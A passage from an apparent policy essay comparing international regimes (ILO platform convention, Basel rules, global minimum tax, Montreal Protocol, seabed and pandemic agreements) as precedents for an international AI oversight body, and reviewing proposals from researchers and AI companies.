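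Many platforms use software to hand out tasks, set pay, rate workers and suspend accounts. Labour lawyers call this algorithmic management. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) sets rules for it, alongside more traditional protections:

| Subject | What a ratifying country must do | Where the duty is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Employment status | Ensure correct classification, mainly by how people work and get paid | "Other elements" may count too |
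| Pay | Ensure at least any applicable minimum wage for employees | For the self-employed, it need only consider one |
| Automated systems | Make platforms tell workers about them and their effect on working conditions | Platforms need not reveal a system's goals or data |
| Decisions by software | Give workers a written explanation of significant harmful decisions, and a review of withheld pay, suspensions and dismissals | The review needs "appropriate human involvement", which may fall short of a full human review |
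| Trade secrets | Protect platforms' commercially sensitive information | Platforms may use this to resist disclosure |

If an app suspends a courier because its software flags possible fraud, the courier can ask for an explanation and a review. It is less clear whether they can do so if a change to the app's ranking formula halves their orders. Bot Populi (2026) notes that the right to review may not cover task allocation, pricing or ranking, though these largely determine what a worker earns. The convention also doesn't require audits or give unions a say in how platforms design their systems.

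Employers shaped much of the ILO's convention on platform labour. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* (2026), written from the workers' side, lists changes that weakened the draft. A duty on platforms not to infringe workers' basic rights became a duty on governments to ensure "responsible use" of automated systems. The standard for pay changed from "adequate" to the minimum wage. The draft required the classification of workers to be guided "primarily" by the facts of the job, but it is now guided "mainly" by them, "among other elements".

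*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) offers a more optimistic reading of the same words, in which they allow a country to presume that a platform worker is an employee. De Stefano, a law professor, assisted the workers' group in the talks. Both readings are plausible, so national legislators and courts will have to choose between them.

The conference adopted the treaty by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, counted by delegate rather than by country. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the British and Indian governments abstained. The American delegate said that overly rigid rules hinder innovation and harm the workers they are supposed to help. Most employers appear to have found the final text acceptable. If they cast about a quarter of the votes, at least two-thirds of them must have voted in favour, given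 how few delegates voted against or abstained.

The convention takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so mid-2027 is the earliest date. Even then it will cover only platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* observes that an office worker whose employer uses comparable software may have different safeguards. The convention also offers little to someone who loses their job to AI. Platforms may even use their workers' data to train systems to replace them. The convention restricts the reuse of personal data, but how tightly will depend on national law.

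#### Cambodia's garment factories

The ILO had more influence in Cambodia, where the United States rewarded good findings by allowing more imports. A 1999 agreement limited Cambodia's clothing exports to the United States, which would raise the limits each year if factories substantially complied with labour law. Neither government trusted Cambodia's badly paid labour inspectors to judge compliance, so they asked the ILO, which had never inspected workplaces before.

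The American government raised Cambodia's export quotas by 9 percent in each of the first three years, then by 12 and 18 percent. According to Polaski (2005), in *Combining Global and Local Forces*, the scheme nearly failed at the start because monitoring was voluntary but the whole country shared the quota increase. A factory could refuse ILO monitors and still get a share of the extra exports without paying for better conditions. The Cambodian government fixed this by reserving export quotas for factories that took part. The ILO also gave each factory time to correct violations and then published the names of those that hadn't. Foreign clothing brands used the reports to choose suppliers.

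Polaski, who had been the US State Department's senior labour official, considered the experiment largely successful. But the American reward ended with the global quota system after 2004. Monitoring continued, and factories still had to take part to get export licences, but Human Rights Watch said the programme had lost clout. Reports on individual factories became confidential, and brands paid to read them. About a decade after the programme began, Stanford Law School's *Monitoring in the Dark* found that wages, bargaining, protection for workers who complained, and basic health and safety had either not improved significantly or got worse.

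The lost reward may not be the whole explanation, because the end of quotas also exposed Cambodia to more competition from other low-cost producers, which would have put pressure on wages anyway. Robertson, drawing on 15 years of experience with the programme, suggests that helping factories learn to improve conditions may work best in the long run. Still, the early years are unusually good evidence that an international monitor can change how private companies behave when a large market acts on its reports.

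### The Basel Committee

Bank regulators have agreed on common rules without a treaty. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, began in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and caused losses abroad. Its standards have no legal force in a country until that country writes them into its own rules.

The best-known standard requires banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to:

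$$\text{capital ratio} = \frac{\text{capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}$$

The 1988 version, Basel I, set a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent. An ordinary company loan of 100 counted in full, so the bank needed 8 of capital. A mortgage of 100 counted as 50, so the bank needed 4.

American banks had a commercial reason to want a global rule, because their regulators made them hold more capital than their fast-growing Japanese rivals. In 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard, which foreign banks had to take seriously if they wanted to do business in New York or London. A wider agreement, Basel I, followed within a year. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it, though most had no seat on the Basel Committee. Investors and foreign supervisors had come to treat compliance as a sign of a sound bank.

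Banks then persuaded regulators that the risk weights were too crude, which was partly true. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate risk with their own models. If a bank's model cut the weight on its mortgages from 50 to 15 percent, the capital it needed for a loan of 100 fell from 4 to 1.2. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock won approval to use its own models in June 2007 and announced a 30 percent rise in its dividend. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The immediate cause was that the bank couldn't renew its short-term borrowing, but it had also been planning to pay capital out to shareholders shortly before it needed that capital itself.

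After the financial crisis, Basel III raised capital requirements. At the largest American banks, the best-quality capital rose from about 5.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12 percent in 2016. The last part of the package, agreed in 2017, limits how much banks can lower their requirements by using their own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of the total under the standard method. If the standard method gives 50 and the bank's model gives 30, the bank must use 36.25.

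The United States had still not put this last part into effect by early December 2026. A 2023 proposal would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by an estimated 19 percent, according to Visbanking's *The Basel III Endgame Reproposal Just Dropped* (2026). Banks campaigned against it, including with advertisements during televised football games. After what Debevoise (2026) calls "significant backlash", regulators issued a new version in March 2026 that would cut large banks' requirements by an estimated 2.4 percent, according to CU Times' *Regulators Propose Lower Capital Requirements for Large Banks, Drawing Industry Response* (2026). A bank that has to hold $100 billion in capital would have needed about $119 billion under the 2023 proposal and would need about $97.6 billion under the 2026 version.

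Other recent changes lower the figure further. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* puts the combined reduction in the main type of required capital at 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the bank. The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

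Delay in one country spread to others. The European Union twice postponed its version of the rules on trading risk, to January 2027, because it didn't want European banks to face tougher requirements than American ones. Britain also postponed its rules to 2027. The industry reasonably argues that excessive capital requirements can make loans scarcer and more expensive. But nobody lobbies on risk weights for the people who lose their jobs in a banking crisis, and the last crisis was 18 years ago.

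Basel is an encouraging precedent for AI in that a small group of regulators with technical knowledge agreed on a standard that much of the world then copied. Like the certification of the 737 MAX, it also shows the danger of letting companies measure their own risk.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that multinational companies with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, ran the talks with the G20 group of large economies.

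Suppose a company can book a profit of 100 either at home, where the tax rate is 25 percent, or abroad, where it is 10 percent. Moving the profit abroad cuts its tax bill from 25 to 10, a gain of 15. Under the minimum tax it also owes a top-up:

$$\text{top-up} = (15\% - 10\%) \times 100 = 5$$

The gain shrinks to 10, so profit shifting still pays, but the low-tax country has less to offer. Companies with staff and factories in a country pay a smaller top-up tax, because the rules exempt a return on payroll and physical assets.

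The agreement sets the order in which countries may collect the top-up tax. The low-tax country can collect the shortfall below the minimum rate itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". A tax haven that refuses to cooperate therefore gives up revenue without becoming more attractive to companies. Ireland, Switzerland and Singapore have all introduced domestic top-up taxes.

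The global minimum tax agreement worked only while other countries were ready to collect the tax that a company's home country did not. The Biden administration helped negotiate the agreement, but Congress never changed American law to comply with it. Republicans objected that foreign governments would be taxing American companies' profits and undoing tax breaks that Congress had granted. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress then considered a higher tax on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule to American companies.

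In June 2025 the G7 gave way and agreed to exempt groups with an American parent, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. On 5 January 2026 the wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions agreed to a package that includes the exemption (Göbel and Behrens, *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed*, 2026). The exemption covers both of the rules that let other countries collect (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors*, 2026). The official reason is that the United States already taxes its companies' foreign profits heavily enough.

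American law has a minimum tax on foreign profits, but it lets a company average its tax rates across countries. Suppose an American group earns 100 in a country that taxes at 20 percent and 100 in one that taxes at 5 percent. The OECD rules apply to each country separately, so the group owes a top-up tax of 10 on the second profit. On a simplified calculation, the American tax is 12.6 percent of the combined 200, or 25.2, less a credit for 90 percent of the 25 in foreign tax, so the group owes only 2.7.

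Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American companies, and Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expect them to become the main way of enforcing the minimum. But low-tax countries now have less reason to keep them. Previously, if a low-tax country didn't collect the top-up from an American company, another country would. Now only the American tax would apply in its place, and a company with enough highly taxed profit elsewhere may owe little of that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so the exemption covers the companies whose profits an AI body would most want to reach, provided they are large enough to fall under the rules.

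The OECD estimated in 2023 that the minimum tax would raise about $220 billion a year worldwide, and lowered the estimate to between $155 billion and $192 billion in 2024. Both figures predate the American exemption, so actual revenue will probably be lower. Governments can spend the money as they like, and the agreement does not reserve any of it for displaced workers or poorer countries.

Technology companies welcomed the 2021 agreement, partly because it was supposed to replace differing national taxes on digital services. In return, countries would have gained the right to tax part of the largest companies' profits wherever their customers are. That half of the agreement never took effect. If it had, a country like Barbados could have taxed some of what a foreign AI developer earns there.

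#### The United Nations tax talks

Many developing countries think the OECD process favours the rich countries that run it. African governments led a push to move tax negotiations to the UN, where every country has one vote. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved terms of reference for a framework convention on international tax cooperation. Nine countries voted against, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Negotiators plan to send the finished text to the Assembly in 2027, along with two narrower agreements. One would cover income from cross-border services, which could include AI that a company sells from abroad.

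The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The remaining countries can still agree on a convention, but it will not bind any country that refuses to ratify it. They could also tax payments to foreign suppliers without American consent, subject to their existing tax treaties, but they would risk retaliation. In June 2025 Canada abandoned its digital services tax the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A smaller country would have found it even harder to resist.

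### The Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every UN member has joined. Countries have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

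The protocol penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting to them, and later restrict products such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. As more countries joined, the market open to an outsider shrank. This is the club logic of the formal models. Members also lost little by applying the penalty, since they were giving up CFCs anyway.

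The Montreal Protocol's trade limits alone would have been hard on poorer countries, which had done little to damage the ozone layer and wanted cheap refrigerators. China and India held back at first. In 1990 the members agreed that richer countries would pay into a fund to cover the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needed $1 million of new equipment to comply, the fund could pay for it. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and decisions need a majority of both groups. Developing countries also got about ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, a modest sum for a global industrial change.

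Producers' interests were at least as important. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC maker, fought regulation for years. By 1986 American producers supported international limits, and in 1988 DuPont announced it would stop making the chemicals. The evidence of ozone damage had become hard to deny, and CFCs made up only about 2 percent of the company's sales. The patents on CFCs had expired long ago, so any competitor could make them. Substitutes would be harder to produce and could earn more, but few customers would pay for them while CFCs remained legal. American companies also feared strict rules at home that European rivals would escape.

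A profitable substitute can still be harmful. Many of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too, again with support from companies that had newer chemicals ready.

Cheating was also easier to detect than it would be with AI. In 2018 scientists noticed, without having to enter a factory, that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. Air measurements later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

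### Seabed mining and pandemic vaccines

The seabed and pandemic agreements commit their parties to sharing something valuable before anyone has produced it. In principle, agreement should be easiest then, because nobody yet knows exactly who will gain most.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, to be the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) issues mining licences and is supposed to distribute part of the proceeds, with particular regard for developing countries. The original terms would also have limited production and made mining companies share technology. The United States refused to join, and other industrial countries also objected. A second agreement in 1994 removed the technology and production rules, but the United States still did not join.

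The ISA has issued about 30 exploration contracts, but by the end of its July 2025 session it had no code for commercial mining and no mining revenue to share. Members disagree about royalties and environmental damage, and about 40 countries want a moratorium or a pause. Any revenue may also be small. For example, if a mine sold $1 billion of metal a year and paid a 5 percent royalty, the ISA would receive $50 million, or roughly $300,000 for each of its 170 or so members if they shared it equally.

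One provision addresses a problem similar to that of workers displaced by AI. Mining cobalt and nickel from the seabed could lower prices and hurt countries that mine these metals on land. The 1982 convention promised those countries compensation or other help, but the 1994 agreement allows an assistance fund to draw only on what the ISA has left after paying its running costs. The countries could therefore lose income before the fund has any money.

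The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, has found a way around the International Seabed Authority (ISA) after working through it for years with the Pacific island state of Nauru as its sponsor. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, and the company's American subsidiary applied within days. The ISA's secretary-general objected that no country may authorise mining on the international seabed by itself. In January 2026 American regulators sped up the process by letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. A company that mines under an American permit would owe the ISA nothing under American law. An AI developer could avoid a benefit-sharing scheme in the same way if the scheme left out even one country with enough chips and investors.

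Vaccines are harder to share because governments want them most when they are scarcest. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries ordered doses early and in bulk. COVAX, the international scheme meant to supply everyone, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered only about one billion by mid-January 2022. India, a major supplier, had stopped most exports during its own outbreak.

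In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement to prevent a repeat. Participating manufacturers would get quick access to samples and genetic data of dangerous germs. In a pandemic, they would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that and offering the rest at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses would provide 20 million, at least 10 million of them free.

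The members left the detailed terms to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until the members adopt the annex. Developing countries want binding contracts because they would be handing over samples in return for doses. Drug companies prefer voluntary arrangements and worry that conditions on samples will slow their research. Governments with large drug industries share that concern and also answer to voters who will expect to be vaccinated first. The United States left the talks and, in January 2026, the WHO.

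A smaller scheme for influenza has got further. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework under which companies that use the flu laboratory network together contribute $28 million a year. Vaccine makers also sign contracts that reserve part of their output in a future flu pandemic. Companies accept these terms because they need the samples. The framework has not yet been tested in a flu pandemic, when governments might block exports whatever the contracts require.

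### Conditions for success

| Case | Few key players | Commercial gain for companies | Cost of staying out | Help for poorer countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO conventions | No | Slight | None | Technical advice | Many standards, uneven compliance |
| Cambodian garments | Yes | Larger exports | Loss of quota | Access to a rich market | Progress until the reward ended |
| Basel capital rules | Yes | Rivals face similar rules | Distrust from investors and regulators | None | More capital, repeated dilution |
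| Minimum tax | Yes | Fewer national digital taxes | Others collect the tax | Slight | Wide adoption, American groups exempt |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Sales of substitutes | Loss of trade | A dedicated fund | Near-complete phase-out |
| Seabed mining | Yes | Recognised right to mine | Disputed legal title | Promised royalties | No mining revenue by mid-2025 |
| Pandemic Agreement | Fairly few | Access to samples | None yet | Promised doses | Adopted without its key terms |

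Seven cases that differ in many ways can't establish a general rule. Having few parties made agreement easier but did not guarantee it, as seabed mining shows. Penalties worked when they cost members little and no large country was exempt. Side payments brought China and India into the agreement on CFCs, but promises of future revenue have achieved much less than money available immediately.

American policy is especially important for AI because most leading frontier developers are American. The United States led the talks on CFCs, where its companies stood to gain. It voted against the platform convention, won an exemption from the minimum tax, never joined the seabed convention and left the WHO. Its policy varies between administrations, but in most of these cases it matched the interests of American companies.

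A global AI body could meet several of the conditions when regulating safety. There are few frontier developers and even fewer makers of advanced chips. Large markets could exclude models that fail a common test, and a developer with good safety methods might welcome a rule that its rivals had to follow. Protecting livelihoods is harder because a developer whose product replaces clerks has no obvious way to earn more by keeping them in work, whereas DuPont could replace CFCs with something more profitable.

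## Designs for an international AI oversight body

Most designs for a global AI body combine features of older organisations. In 2023, Maas and Villalobos described seven models that cover nearly all the options. Most of these match one of four institutions that Ho and colleagues outlined the same year.

| Model in Maas and Villalobos | What the body would do | Older example | Closest institution in Ho and colleagues |
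|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Assess what AI can do and what the risks are | The UN's climate science panel | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus | Bring governments to agree on goals and norms | UN climate conferences | None |
| Policy coordination | Align national rules | ICAO | Advanced AI Governance Organisation |
| Enforcement | Check compliance and penalise breaches | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organisation |
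| Emergency response | Warn of incidents and coordinate the reaction | The WHO's outbreak alerts | None |
| Joint research | Pool money and scientists | CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |
| Benefit distribution | Spread access to AI | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The AI Safety Project would give outside researchers the computing power and model access that usually only companies have. Ho and colleagues warned that it might also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman had already argued for an international AI agency in the 2021 book *We, the Robots?*. The agency would offer a bargain like the IAEA's, with help for beneficial uses in return for limits on the most dangerous ones.

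### Certifying countries

A global body could check governments and leave them to check companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), under the name jurisdictional certification. The scheme has four steps:

1. An international organisation writes minimum standards for national AI regulation.
2. Its auditors examine whether a country's laws and regulator meet them.
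3. A country that passes receives a certificate, which it can later lose.
4. Members ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods contain AI or companies used AI to make them. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

Companies' secrets would stay with their home regulator, as in aviation. This makes the scheme easier to accept, but auditors who look only at laws and staffing could miss a dangerous model, as ICAO's audits missed the flaw in the 737 MAX. The scheme also leaves out military AI.

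The import ban is the scheme's main source of power, and it could do a lot of damage. Suppose a country sells $10 billion of goods a year to members, and 40 percent of those goods come from factories that use AI. If a ministry fails an audit and the country loses its certificate, it could lose $4 billion in annual sales, and factory workers could lose their jobs. A ban limited to AI software would spare those workers, but it would barely affect a country that exports no AI software. A ban on American AI products would also hurt the members that imposed it, since many of them have no good substitute.

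### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield would start with domestic rules and add an international agency, an agreement on chips and an allied laboratory.

Within each country, a company would first have to notify its government before a very large training run. Later it would also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually it might need separate approvals to start training and to release the model. Companies would also have to protect their models better. By 2024, no developer had reached the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, which would probably be enough to stop a cybercrime gang.

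The international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. It could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and progressing to trial inspections of data centres. The chip agreement, under which only certified countries could import the most advanced chips, would start with a registry that gives each chip an identity number. Random audits would come next, followed by controls built into the chips.

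Belfield argues that regulators could focus on five to ten very large companies because the AI supply chain is highly concentrated. Many steps in the chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Under one proposal, an auditor would send a puzzle to a randomly chosen chip that a company has declared idle. If the answer arrives late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The check would reveal little about the company's work, because the auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

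The design depends on computing power remaining a good guide to what a model can do. Regulators have used $10^{26}$ operations as a threshold for extra scrutiny, and Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it still covers only a few models. But if training methods improved threefold a year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train now would take about $10^{25}$ in two years, and would fall below the threshold even if regulators never raised it. Belfield accepts that large algorithmic improvements would make these institutions much less compelling.

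### A shared laboratory

CERN's member states contribute according to national income and have one vote each, and the laboratory publishes its results. An AI laboratory organized this way could carry out the largest training runs itself, which would remove much of the commercial pressure to release first.

Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded, then absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. This order may suit American politics, but it leaves China outside while the laboratory becomes more powerful. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest model, fewer competitors lower the risk of disaster and more enmity raises it, so an allied laboratory could raise or lower the risk.

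Cost is another difficulty. Belfield expects that training the largest model of 2030 could take tens of millions of advanced chips, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. If governments spent $200 billion over five years, the annual bill of $40 billion would be more than twenty times CERN's budget. They would also have to persuade companies to hand over their most valuable work, or compensate the shareholders.

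An AI laboratory modelled on CERN could not be as open as CERN, because publishing a dangerous model would defeat the laboratory's purpose. A laboratory limited to safety research, like the AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues, would be far cheaper and could publish more, but it would not stop companies from racing to build more powerful AI.

### A platform inside the United Nations

A World Internet Conference report of November 2025, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, proposes a global platform built on the UN's existing digital technology office. Its mandate would come from the General Assembly, where each country has one vote. It would first coordinate the UN bodies that already deal with AI, such as UNESCO on ethics and the International Telecommunication Union on technical standards. Conventions could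 later place binding duties on member states.

An appendix lists 25 mechanisms. The boldest is an emergency protocol under which countries could jointly suspend risky experiments, halt a model's deployment or freeze financial flows. Another would pay for research and infrastructure in poorer countries through funds at the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Duties would vary with a country's wealth and technical capacity. None of the 25 mechanisms addresses lost jobs or incomes.

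The penalties look weak compared with these ambitions. The main one links a country's violations to its international reputation, a penalty that would matter little to a government that already rejects the platform's authority. The United States has left the WHO and the UN tax talks, so it may well refuse to let the General Assembly decide when an American company must stop an experiment. A platform without the United States could still help other countries test and buy AI, but most frontier developers would be outside it.

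### The companies' proposals

OpenAI has supported some kind of international body since 2023, but its description has changed. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named two possible models, the IAEA and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. The American government set up ICANN in 1998 and gave up oversight of it in 2016, so ICANN is a precedent for an American-led body that became international, although the change took 18 years.

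In May 2026, hours before President Trump met China's President Xi Jinping, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). The following month, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed. One reason they gave was that the incentives created by commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

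Altman then took a milder proposal to the G7 summit in France, calling for a forum "for discussion" that would set testing standards and analyse risks, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic's head, Amodei, and Google DeepMind's, Demis Hassabis, wanted a coalition led by the United States. The meeting produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

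In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, Altman added an incentive to join the forum. It would make AI available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would also act as a check on the developers and "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

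Access to the best models is a weaker incentive when countries can download good alternatives. Suppose a country would gain 10 a year from the best American models and could gain 7 from models that anyone can download. The forum can then withhold a benefit worth only 3, and a country that has to spend 5 on compliance will stay out. If the best models are far ahead, the incentive is stronger, but the country also depends more on a few foreign suppliers. Cutting off a country would also reduce developers' sales, which gives them a reason to oppose the penalty.

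It is even less clear how the forum would restrain a developer. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside data centres. In September, Lehane (2026) offered a partial answer in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which called for mandatory American safety rules. Compatible international standards would cover, among other things, when development should slow or stop. If Congress passed the safety rules, American courts and officials could enforce them on OpenAI, which an international forum could not do by itself.

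Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that reviews would start as voluntary and could become a condition of market access. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that developers would share new models 30 days before launch, and that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. Federal supervision would help because rivals that agreed among themselves to slow down could face antitrust claims.

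Amodei's plan, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is the most detailed of the chief executives' plans. It starts with an American regulator like the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

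Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition with compatible rules. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries, and each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. His proposal resembles Belfield's chip agreement but is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's invitation to China. An agreement that includes China would do more to slow its race with the United States. Amodei's coalition would be easier to start and could give its members leverage in later talks.

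The proposals also differ on speed. A release test lets a company move as fast as it likes if each model passes. In Gan's model of three competing developers, a common limit on speed reduced the risk of catastrophe much more than extra safety work did. Hassabis's body and the organisation Altman and Pachocki describe could at least coordinate such a limit. Amodei writes that stronger measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, have asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

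### Who would pay, decide and benefit

| Design | Who pays | Who decides | What stays confidential | Jobs and incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Member states, if it follows ICAO | An elected council, if it follows ICAO | Company files, held by the home regulator | Outside its purpose |
| Belfield's institutions | Governments and companies, for the laboratory | The United States leads the laboratory | What each chip is computing | Access and shared benefits |
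| Laboratory like CERN | States, by national income | One vote per state | Dangerous models and methods | Possibly cheaper access |
| World Internet Conference platform | Development funds pay for help to poorer countries | The General Assembly gives the mandate | Unsettled; companies would have duties to disclose | Training and infrastructure |
| Altman's forum | Unsettled | The United States leads; governments and experts take part | Unsettled | Access to AI |
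| Hassabis's standards body | The industry | The body, under federal supervision | Unreleased models | Outside its purpose |
| Amodei's coalition | Unsettled | Each state for itself | Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Joint support for workers |

Amodei's coalition is the only design in the table that would respond directly to job losses. Its members would coordinate economic support, because unemployment can spread across borders. If American companies laid off many people, for example, those people would buy fewer Mexican goods, and Mexican factories would cut jobs too. Amodei suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. Taxes on capital gains or on the companies that benefit could pay for that support.

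These ideas are much less developed than the safety tests. The coalition could not make a member tax its AI companies or compensate workers in another country. Anthropic elsewhere describes support for workers as a task for governments. This is reasonable because governments run benefit systems and companies don't, but it doesn't help a country that loses jobs to a foreign supplier it cannot tax.

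The other designs treat access to AI as the main economic benefit. A cheaper model could help a clinic in Kenya or a small exporter in Peru, but it could also help a call centre's owner replace staff, who would gain little from access unless someone compensated them.

### Rules that favour incumbents

A regulator can protect large companies from competition even if no one acts corruptly. If certification cost $20 million per model, that would be 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion and 20 percent for a start-up that earns $100 million. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

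Lehane proposes applying the rules only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. This protects a start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists, but not one about to catch up with OpenAI. The danger also depends on who sets the threshold. A committee of incumbents could set it just below the capability of the next competitor's model, or leave a risk that their own products create out of the rules.

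Companies already take part in the technical groups that write such details. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work with the main international committee on AI standards, an American government consortium, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it helped found. Regulators need companies' expertise, although the 737 MAX showed the danger of depending on it too much.

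OpenAI's plan for American regulation would have federal rules override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the plan specifies this override far more fully than the risk thresholds, the tests or the organisations that would run the tests. This difference in detail is some evidence of the company's priorities. OpenAI has since endorsed several Californian safety bills, so its interest in a single set of rules has not stopped it from supporting state laws while Congress delays.

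Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, worries that purely technical standards would leave out how companies treat rivals and customers. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026), he argues that such standards would solve the companies' problem of conflicting national rules and let governments appear to act. He wants governments and civil society to help write broader standards that also cover this conduct. For example, a company that controls scarce computing power might have to offer it to independent developers.

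Wheeler also insists that the standards be enforceable, citing the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee as precedents. The Basel rules are a mixed precedent, given the long delay by the United States in implementing their last part. An AI standard would need a penalty for powerful members that delay, such as loss of access to other members' markets. Wheeler names job displacement among AI's effects, but the proposed standards concentrate on competition.

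Other critics think this kind of regulator would slow the industry down. The investor David Sacks said Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei would limit the regulator to four dangers, which partly answers this objection because an examiner could not delay a model over its politics or its effect on jobs. But this limit would also prevent the regulator from addressing economic harm.

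Amodei would allow private organisations to do the testing under government supervision. If developers chose and paid their own examiners, a strict examiner would lose customers to a lenient one. A government could prevent this by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the examiner itself. An international body could do the same and assign each model an examiner from outside the developer's home country. Developers would probably object that foreign examiners might leak their secrets, so the examiners might have to accept managed access, as chemical inspectors do.

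### What inspectors could check today

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess nuclear programmes and discusses three of them in detail. They range from a public database, which researchers could build now, to confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre, which would require a new agency with legal powers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 technical checks by how close they are to use. Some of the main options from both papers are:

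| Check | What it could show | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public sources | New models, incidents, chip shipments | Yes | Misses well-kept secrets |
| Voluntary company reports | Test results, misuse, total computing | Partly | Companies choose what to report |
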